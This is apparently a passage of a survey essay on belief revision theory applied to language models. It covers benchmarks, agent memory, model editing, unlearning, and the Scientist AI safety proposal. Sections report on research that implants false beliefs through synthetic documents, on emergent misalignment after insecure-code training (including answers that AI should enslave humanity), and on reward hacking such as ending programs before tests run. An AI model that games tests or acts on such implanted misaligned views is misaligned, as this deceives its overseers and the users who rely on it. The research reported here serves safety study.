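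*AGM-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, satisfy the postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, as Success and Consistency require. But they systematically violated Inclusion and dropped beliefs unrelated to the new information. Over several revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs the new evidence didn't affect. The two reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but got worse faster over a series.

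One possible explanation is that longer reasoning makes a model more attached to what it already believes. *Martingale Score* proposes measuring this with the principle that a rational agent can't predict which way its next evidence will move its credence. If a model's current credence predicts the direction of its next change, something other than evidence is affecting that credence.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a program can calculate the correct beliefs after every turn. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule determines which triples of numbers count as examples, and the model must list every candidate rule that fits the evidence. The candidates correspond to possible worlds. Suppose they are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is above 10". If the model is told that 1, 2, 3 is an example, it should rule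 out the second. If the model is then corrected and told that 1, 2, 3 is *not* an example, it should bring back the second and rule out the first. An agent that had permanently deleted the second candidate, as in conditioning, couldn't bring it back. The model has to return to its list of evidence and work out the consequences again.

The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed on this task. A case counts as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of three attempts, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

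| Version of the model | New evidence changes nothing | A correction changes the answer | Irrelevant remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| With instructions for tracking the evidence | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Trained on this task | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Trained on the other task, diagnosing circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% |

The training used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for how closely its list matched the correct one. Training carried over from one task to the other better than in the retraction study, perhaps because both BeliefTrack tasks involve listing every hypothesis that fits the evidence. It also helped the model handle irrelevant remarks, such as appeals to authority, although the training included none.

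Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank all the candidates. A model sometimes ranked a correct candidate first and then left it out of its list, so the beliefs researchers attribute to a model can depend on how they ask.

Studies of credence suggest that larger models update better in some respects. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that the credences of larger and more capable pre-trained models fit Bayes' theorem more closely. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of observations, but better inference did not reliably improve their predictions.

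There are fewer tests of stronger models. In a pilot with 135 rule-discovery examples containing irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20% and 47%. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came out nearly a year earlier. These figures therefore don't describe the strongest models of December 2026.

### When breaking a postulate is reasonable

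A model that violates a postulate hasn't always made a mistake. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that AGM describes rational revision, so real cases may be counterexamples to its postulates. The postulates can still be right if these cases occur because people reason badly. But in the examples of the red lights and the three composers, a sensible agent violates Vacuity.

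*AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as a requirement of minimal change, but Inclusion limits only what an agent adds. A model violates it by drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the new information. This is an error in an artificial puzzle that supplies all the premises, but it may be reasonable in ordinary conversation, as when the trekker in Nepal hears that it is raining in Boston and infers that there is cable television nearby.

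*AGM-Bench* uses "Preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs should stay the same, which is closer to Parikh's axiom. In the standard theory, Preservation is another name for Vacuity, as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes. The trivial update, which keeps only the new information, obeys all eight AGM postulates but fails the benchmark's test, so here the test is a better guide to good behaviour than the postulates are.

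Natural revision also satisfies the formal rules but can lose unaffected beliefs over several revisions, as in the example of the red animal. A high score on Success is good only if the new information should be believed.

### Agent memories as belief bases

Some AI agents keep a written memory between conversations. Belief revision theory fits these memories better than it fits a conversation, because a list of stored sentences is a finite belief base that anyone can inspect, and a program can add or remove entries exactly.

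*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Young Bin Park, 2026) describes a commercial system called Kumiho in terms of belief revision. Each item in its memory, such as a user's colour preference, has a series of versions, and a tag marks the current one. The tagged versions make up the belief base. To revise a belief, the agent adds a new version and moves the tag. To give up a belief (contraction), it removes the tag or marks the item as out of use. Old versions remain in storage, so a human can check what the agent believed last month, but ordinary searches skip them.

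Young Bin Park proves that these operations satisfy the basic AGM postulates from Success to Extensionality, as well as Relevance and core-retainment. By design, the system does not satisfy Recovery, and it is not yet known whether it satisfies the two supplementary postulates. The system also records which entries depend on others, so when one changes, it can list the conclusions that may need review. These records restore some of the information that Doyle's truth maintenance system kept and AGM left out.

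The proofs apply only once the memory contains structured entries, which a language model has to write. The model turns "the user prefers cool tones" into an item name, a field and a value. If it files this under a different name from the old preference for warm tones, both can remain current. The agent also replaces each version as a whole, so if a version contains three beliefs and only one changes, it has to copy the other two into the new version or lose them. Abe would lose q in the same way on giving up p if his base contained the single sentence p & q.

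*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how much belief revision depends on recognising that two sentences are about the same fact. It contains 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. A memory that stores every statement and returns the one most similar to the question gives an outdated answer 53% of the time, because the old and new statements match the question about equally well.

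A memory system can keep an outdated statement from being retrieved by overwriting it, if the system can find it. When every statement uses the full name, exact matching of names puts the current fact first for 97% of questions. When later statements use short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure falls to 17%. A program with a list of short forms reaches 78%, close to the 83% that the same kind of memory achieves when it always recognises that two statements are about the same fact.

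Outdated statements in a memory's results can mislead a model even when the newest statement comes first. Murshed compared two memories that always returned the same top result, one of which also returned outdated statements. When the results showed no dates, the outdated statements lowered accuracy by about 30 points for one model and 66 for the other.

Sagan's move between teams is a case of update, because the old statement was true when the agent stored it. Friedman and Halpern suggest dating every sentence, which would remove the contradiction, since Sagan can ride for one team one year and another the next. But the agent would still have to work out which dated sentence answers a question about today.

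### Conflicts that nobody states

A memory can become outdated even if the user never mentions the same fact again. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two messages are logically compatible, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes, at least for now.

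The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Each scenario has three tests: a direct question about whether the old belief still holds, a request that assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and a neutral request, such as one for a commuting plan. In each table cell, the first figure is for scenarios where both messages concern the same matter, such as where the user lives. The second is for scenarios like the broken leg, where a change in one matter undermines a belief about another.

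| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the outdated assumption | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

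The first column alone overstates how well Gemini 3.1 Pro revises beliefs. The model could usually recognise the change when asked, but it often went along with a request that assumed the outdated belief. *Operative Contexts* draws a related distinction between what an agent has stored and the information that guides its behaviour.

Most of LightMem's wrong answers came after its search had found the new message. For neutral requests, the search found the message 68% of the time, but 79% of the answers in those cases were wrong. When a new message arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old entry, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

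In belief revision theory, a base containing "the user cycles to work" and "the user has a broken leg" is consistent. It becomes inconsistent only when combined with the belief that people with broken legs can't cycle, which the agent has in its weights but not in its memory. A system could therefore satisfy every postulate for bases when revising the memory alone and never remove the entry about cycling. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty in applying AGM to agents, whose beliefs may be spread across memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters.

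Some failures on *STALE* may not be mistakes. In another of its examples, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions extreme dry heat and a scorpion in their boot. To pass, the assistant must conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so asking before changing its records seems at least as reasonable.

CUPMem checks for conflicts when new information arrives. It finds old entries that the information might affect, including entries on other subjects, and keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks the matter as unknown, which is like contraction. CUPMem scored 68% using GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% alone. But CUPMem acted on the change in fewer than half the cases.

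In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the broken-leg scenarios for an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. Their method checks each old memory against what has happened since. It scored 89% with Gemini 3 Flash, while the best of the five simpler methods they ran on all their models scored 70%. With Qwen3.5-122B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, it scored 52% and 54%, compared with 30% and 27% for the simpler methods. Their method brought no consistent gain on a benchmark where messages state explicitly what has changed. In a smaller comparison using the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 81% against their method's 59%, but used four times as many tokens.

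Xiong and colleagues also show how overall accuracy can hide a failure to revise. On a third benchmark, an agent that discarded all its old memories, the memory equivalent of the trivial update, scored at least 96% overall, although it kept none of the information that was still valid.

Another approach stores the belief state outside the model. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) argues that one often can't assume language models have stable internal beliefs, and uses a separate program to store the official beliefs and apply the update rule. The models supply hypotheses, arguments and evidence. *Belief Engine* similarly stores evidence outside the model and uses a fixed formula to adjust an agent's position in a debate. Such a program applies its rule exactly, but something still has to judge what each argument supports. If a language model does this, its judgement depends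 on beliefs in its weights, which the program doesn't revise.

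## Changing what a trained network believes

To change the beliefs in a language model's weights, a developer has to change the weights. In model editing, the developer tries to make a trained network treat a chosen statement as true, and in unlearning, to make it lose information.

### How developers change the weights

Targeted editing starts with a single fact, such as the title of Beyoncé's latest album, an example from *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024). The developer adjusts the weights until the network completes the prompt "Beyoncé's latest album is" with *Cowboy Carter* instead of *Renaissance*. Some methods look for the parts of the network associated with the fact and alter only those. Others use a few steps of ordinary training on the prompt and its answer.

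Synthetic-document fine-tuning gives the network much more to learn from. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They started from several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and some consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the network to predict the text, as in its original training.

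| Method | What the developer supplies | Closest AGM operation |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted editing | A prompt and the answer it should get | Revision by one sentence |
| Synthetic documents | A description of how things would be if the sentence were true | Revision by that sentence and many others |
| Unlearning | A subject or a body of text to lose | Contraction |

The first two are closer to expansion if the network had no view on the matter, for instance because the event happened after its training data ended. Contraction should leave an agent with no view, so if a network confidently gives a wrong answer after unlearning, its beliefs have been revised instead.

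### The problems that editing inherited

Hase and colleagues pointed out that researchers who treat model editing as belief revision inherit its unsolved problems. They listed twelve.

Five of the problems concern what an edited model ought to believe. A model that learns Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots might conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian, the same difficulty as with Verdi and Bizet. The right conclusion also depends on the model's background beliefs, which no earlier study of editing had taken into account, as far as Hase and colleagues knew. An edit usually comes without a source, so the model has no indication of whether to trust it. Some edits would change so much that nobody can list their consequences. For example, if a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo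 astronauts brought cheese back to Earth. Finally, a model with other work to do shouldn't spend unlimited effort on keeping its beliefs coherent.

Three more problems concern how edited models are tested. If a model learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should change its credence that the species is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Many test sentences, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to have a clear answer. Almost all tests replaced true answers with false ones, but developers need to correct a model's mistakes, which earlier work had found harder.

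The last four concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all. One is that a network learns to predict text from a fixed collection, which never requires it to revise a belief when the world changes, so a few more steps of the same training may not amount to rational revision. Another is that a model can express a credence of 80% either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by adding "I am 80% sure". An edit that changes the probability may not change the wording.

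### Edits that don't reach their consequences

An AGM agent that comes to believe p also believes p's consequences. To see how far a network falls short of this, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata, an online database of facts, to build an artificial world where they could calculate what the network should believe. In this world, some properties make others more likely. Someone who studied at a school of architecture, for example, is more likely to be an architect.

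They trained a small network of 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. They then made 5,000 edits to the network, giving the Bayesian model the same new information each time. For the edits that should also have changed another answer about the same subject, the table shows how often the network's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's.

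| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Another fact about the same subject, which should change | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Another kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits worked and barely affected other subjects. But after an edit changed where the network believed someone had studied, it almost never gave the correct updated answer about that person's occupation. The edits therefore did extremely well by the version of minimal change that counts altered beliefs, but failed almost completely by the Bayesian standard.

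The network also failed at logic. After learning to complete "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with "San Salvador University", it did not accept the whole sentence as true. But it hadn't learned what "not", "and" and "or" meant before the edits either, so a larger model might do better.

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims in a model more than 800 times larger, Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit, a leading targeted editing method, still performed poorly, but training on synthetic documents worked much better. The trained model typically relied on the implanted claim when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

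One likely reason is that the documents spell out many of the consequences. In support of this, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models used new information better in related questions when they learned it through stories than when they learned it as isolated facts. If so, the developer is supplying some of the consequences that logical closure adds automatically in AGM.

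The problem persists in newer kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports edits to two models that generate text by filling in blanks. The edited models correctly answered 33% and 50% of questions about the edits' logical consequences, but these figures come from only nine and eight edits, respectively.

Even a successfully implanted belief can leave a model inconsistent. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the correct inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

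### No list of sentences to keep or drop

When an AGM agent gives up a belief, it chooses which of its other beliefs to keep. A developer changing a trained network can't make that choice one belief at a time, because the same weights support many beliefs.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The test used about 353,000 automatically generated multiple-choice questions, some close in meaning to the biology that the methods were supposed to remove and others further away. All eight methods reduced accuracy most on the closest questions and less on more distant ones. Removing information about viruses, for example, may also make a model worse at questions about allergies. The pattern was nearly identical in three other models, which suggests that it depends on the method more than on the model.

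Under the Relevance postulate for belief bases, beliefs about allergies would be kept unless they helped to imply something about viruses. The unlearned networks, however, could lose beliefs just because their subject was close to viruses.

Side effects can also reach facts with no obvious connection to the edit if the network represents them in a similar way. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the result of an edit as

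F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

where F is the original set of facts, ΔF the intended edits and R(ΔF) their unintended effects. AGM has no equivalent of the last term, because the input and the agent's plausibility order determine every change.

The input also differs. AGM gives the agent a sentence, while training gives a network text, and the network may not learn what the text says. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe the claim. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres gold in 2024. Asked about a race against Sheeran, the models answered that Sheeran would win easily. According to the press report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, adding corrections that named the real winner still left the average rate of belief across six claims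 at 39.9%. In AGM terms, an input of ¬p had produced a belief in p, the reverse of what the success postulate requires.

### Distance in weights and distance in belief

A developer who defines minimal change as the edit that moves the weights least may not get the smallest change in belief, because distance in weights is a poor guide to distance in belief. In a simple network, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. If a developer swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, many of the weights may change a great deal, yet the network gives exactly the same answer to every question. A tiny change in weights can also reverse an answer, for example if the network answers "locked" whenever some total is above zero and the total is 0.01.

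The model that training starts from also matters. Developers train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further to make it an assistant. When they train on synthetic documents, they usually start from the finished assistant. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) instead trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in weights to the assistant, a method they call grafting.

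In their main experiments, the documents described AI systems with particular habits, such as a concern for animal welfare, and mentioned invented companies and people. Both methods made the assistant Qwen3-14B believe that these were real, with average probabilities of 95% for direct training and 98% for grafting. They differed in what else they changed:

| Measure | Original assistant | Direct training | Grafting |
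|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Probability that Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Strength and consistency of preferences, out of 100 | 65 | 33 | 45 |

The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter. Nutter and colleagues suggest that direct training interferes with what the assistant learned in its later training. Grafting also reduced the damage in the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), though by less. A drawback of grafting is that in Llama 3.3 70B the habits themselves showed much less strongly until a further stage of training.

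How the beliefs changed also depends on how they are measured. When asked, the models trained directly treated fictional things as more real than before. Measurements of their internal activity suggested instead that real things now seemed less real to them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Parikh's axiom says that an agent should revise only its beliefs about the subject of the input. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that nothing like this held when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write computer code with security flaws. Nature Asia reports that the trained version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, some saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original.

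A referee's report in the study's *Peer Review File* notes that the effect does not appear when the training examples show users asking for insecure code. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain it. The model may learn something about the kind of assistant that would give people such code unasked. Nature Asia's English summary says it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads.

The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some test questions produced much more misalignment than others. They also found that a model's internal activity on the questions before the narrow training could help predict its scores afterwards. The change does resemble a revision in this respect, since the result depends on the agent's earlier state as well as the input.

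In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use an implanted belief to prevent this kind of spread. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before any tests can run. A model that learns to do this can become misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case largely removes the wider misalignment.

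Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted beforehand would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. The documents had also made it somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to hack, but the difference between the two models remained when the researchers left that test out.

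In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views. Models that later learned to hack did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones, such as the link between hacking and misbehaviour.

As with Ann and Ben, a model's belief set does not reveal its whole belief state. Tests of a model's current answers may not show how further training will change them.

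### Whose belief is it?

AGM assumes a single agent with a single belief set. Hase and colleagues describe two views on which a language model is not such an agent. On the first, the model simulates the many authors whose text it learned from, and only the simulated characters have beliefs, so it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. On the second, the model is more like a database, and its builders are responsible for any contradictions it contains. Later training encourages models to give true and consistent answers, which is some reason to attribute beliefs to the assistant itself, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how much effect this training has.

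Slocum and colleagues' experiments offer a partial way to distinguish a model's own belief from a role it is playing. When they put a false claim in a model's instructions, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it if told to answer according to what it really believed. A model trained on synthetic documents usually kept the claim under the same pressure, and even after a second model argued against it for several turns. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic science or history, as AGM would predict, since deeply entrenched beliefs are hard to dislodge.

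Slocum and colleagues also tested the network with probes, simple classifiers that distinguish true statements from false ones based on its internal activity. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. They did so even for claims given in the instructions, which the model would readily abandon, so a probe's result is not enough to establish a firm belief. Stricter probes, trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues caution that detecting a difference need not mean the model disbelieves the claim, since the probes may have picked up on the style of the documents.

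If a network plays several characters, one could give each its own belief set, but this is difficult because the characters share weights. Nutter and colleagues found that grafting can transfer the broad misalignment caused by narrow training as well as factual beliefs. A developer who adds a change in weights to alter a factual belief may therefore alter a character unintentionally.

### Where a minimality rule does work

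Some trained systems are simple enough for rules of belief change to apply to them. One example is a Boolean classifier, which gives a yes-or-no answer based on yes-or-no features. *Editing Boolean Classifiers* (Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, 2023) describes a bank's classifier that approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income, owns a home and has no debts. Alice, who works at the bank, is sure that the classifier should approve three applicants it would reject. None of them has a high income, but all three have repaid an earlier loan. Bob has no debts but doesn't own a home, while Cindy and Dan own their homes but have debts.

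AGM revision would give the wrong result here, because it treats worlds as rivals, only one of which can be actual. But many applicants can deserve a loan, so approving Bob is no reason to reject anyone else. Schwind and colleagues therefore adapt the postulates:

- The edited classifier approves all the new examples.
- If it already approved them, nothing changes.
- Logically equivalent classifiers and examples give equivalent results.
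- If the edited classifier already approves some further examples, including them in the original batch would have made no difference.

They prove a representation theorem for these rules. Like the AGM postulates, though, the rules permit very different results, and all four of these edits obey them:

| Edit | Who gets a loan afterwards |
|---|---|
| Basic | Everyone approved before, and anyone with the same features as Bob, Cindy or Dan |
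| Dilation, which accepts the nearest profiles until it includes the new examples | Anyone with a high income, a home or no debts |
| Drastic | Only people with the same features as Bob, Cindy or Dan |
| Trivial | Everyone |

The basic edit is the most cautious, but it does not generalise to similar applicants. Dilation does, perhaps more broadly than a bank would like, and the bank still has to decide which applicants count as similar.

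These rules assume that Alice is right. Training data usually contain errors, so *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) drops the success postulate. Each example slightly shifts a ranking like Spohn's and also affects similar cases. On standard datasets, the learner did slightly better than naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and found a larger share of the positive cases than most of the other methods tested.

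Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, goes further and describes the ordinary training of small networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs as a series of lexicographic revisions and contractions. This shows that the theory can describe such training. It is weaker evidence that the rules constrain the training, because lexicographic revision can produce almost any change when given suitable inputs.

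For language models, the most promising version of minimal change is to alter the probabilities of their outputs as little as possible. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways to teach a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards its own successful attempts. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and tool use, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better when both methods did equally well on the new task.

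The size of the change in weights did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. A better predictor was how far its answers *on the new task* had moved from the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is its new probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this quantity over the task's prompts. A curve based on the average accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models.

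The image network had to label a handwritten digit as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose that it sees a 4 and originally divides its probability between the labels 4, 8 and 9. There are many ways to raise the total for even labels to 0.99:

| Version | Label 4 | Label 8 | Label 9 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
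| Keeps the ratio of 4 to 8 | 0.707 | 0.283 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Strongly favours 8 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.66 |

Jeffrey's rule gives the second row. For any fixed total probability of the correct answers, it minimizes the divergence, because it preserves the probability ratios among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the examples contain. To check that forgetting depended on the divergence from the original model, Shenfeld and colleagues chose training labels for the image network that kept this divergence as small as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

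A developer can measure this distance without listing a model's beliefs, so it is far more usable than a comparison of belief sets. But it predicts only how well a model keeps its old abilities, which is one part of good revision. The edits in Hase and colleagues' experiment left most other answers intact but failed to change the ones that should have changed as a result. Jose and Stastny's models became broadly misaligned through reinforcement learning, the method that caused less forgetting in these experiments.

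## Whether alignment needs more than well-behaved beliefs

Suppose developers overcame these problems and built an AI whose beliefs were consistent and responded properly to evidence, and which reported them honestly. The sufficiency thesis is that this AI would need nothing more to be safe to rely on.

There is a good case for the thesis. Many of the failures in earlier sections, such as giving in to a user's pressure or planning around an outdated memory, are failures to believe the right thing. A system that only answers questions has no plans of its own to protect, and people with accurate, honest answers can decide for themselves what to do. But the thesis depends on four premises:

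1. An agent that revises its beliefs well will come to have true ones.
2. An agent with true beliefs about what people want will act on them.
3. The agent's reports match its beliefs.
4. An agent that acts on its beliefs can guarantee that it will obey a safety rule.

### A predictor without goals

The nearest real proposal is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing it. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they want to build a system with as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting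 like one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current design:

- **Sorting the data.** Measurements, proofs and the results of running code enter the training data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. Whether the claim is true remains a hidden variable for the system to estimate.
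- **Predicting.** The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its training target is the credence that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have after conditioning on all the data. A component called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch makes a conjecture easier to judge.
- **Releasing the answer.** Separate program code asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer, and how likely if it doesn't. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the code withholds it.

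In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate will lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

The training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero explains why with the example of a footballer who wants to predict a match correctly and can do so by predicting defeat and then playing badly. A system rewarded when its forecasts came true would have a similar reason to steer events.

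Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even with the release check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

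The proof takes only a few lines, so the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, which rarely arise by chance and which training does not reward. Rarity alone is not enough, since networks that can do physics are also extremely rare among random ones, and training finds them. The argument therefore depends mainly on C. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it became misaligned in many other ways that the training had not rewarded. Their model learned by imitating examples, which the Predictor is not supposed to do, but the result shows that training can have broad effects that its designers did not intend.

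Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for sorting the data but give no finished algorithm. LawZero's research page lists two papers about the proposal and one experiment on existing language models. LawZero announced in July 2026 that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components, and in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

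### Honest but wrong

The theorems about reaching the truth depend on a suitable prior and suitable data, and so does Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the ideal reasoner's credences from the truth, and promise only that the Predictor will approximate those credences. They assume separately that an ideal reasoner with the same data would recognise the relevant dangers. Their safety theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

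For example, suppose two common cleaning products form a poisonous gas when mixed, but nothing in the data suggests this. The Predictor may honestly say that a recipe combining them is harmless. The best reply is that an honest reasoner will be uncertain where it has little data, so a cautious threshold will block the answer. This works if the reasoner assigns the danger enough probability. If its prior makes such reactions extremely improbable, it will be confident and wrong without breaking any rule. Better evidence or a better prior would help, but a concept of knowledge would not.

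The design also assumes that a network can learn the difference between "someone claimed that p" and "p". Mayne and colleagues' models came to believe claims that their training documents had flagged as false, so ordinary training does not reliably teach this difference. Bengio and colleagues plan instead to train the Predictor to estimate whether each recorded claim is true, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether this works across subjects.

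Even perfect accuracy would not always determine which prediction a system should give. A bank might fail if a trusted system predicted its failure and survive if the system predicted its survival, so either prediction would be true. Bengio and colleagues would have the separate program code choose between such predictions by explicit criteria, such as which one leads to less harm, so the choice depends on values.

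### Believing that something is good

LawZero states that the Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. People have to define the harm it should help prevent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm robust to optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think their definition can be less robust because they use it to check answers, not to train the Predictor.

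Could an AI that acts get its values from its beliefs? In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis defended the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs alone never move us to act. We act to serve our desires, and beliefs tell us how. Lewis's opponent holds that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. For any sentence A, let Å be the sentence "A would be good". The opponent's thesis, called Desire as Belief, is then:

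V(A) = P(Å)

Here P is the agent's credence, and V(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) is the average value of the worlds where A is true, weighted by each world's probability given A.

Lewis proved that the thesis leads to contradictions. A small example shows the problem. Let A be "the alarm stays on tonight". The agent starts with equal credence in four cases, then learns that at least one of A and Å is true:

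| Alarm stays on | Staying on would be good | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| yes | no | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no | no | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent's credence that it would be good for the alarm to stay on rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so by the thesis its desire should rise too. But V(A) depends only on the first two rows, which are still equally probable, so the desire stays at 1/2. The same conflict arises for any agent that starts with some credence in each of the four cases.

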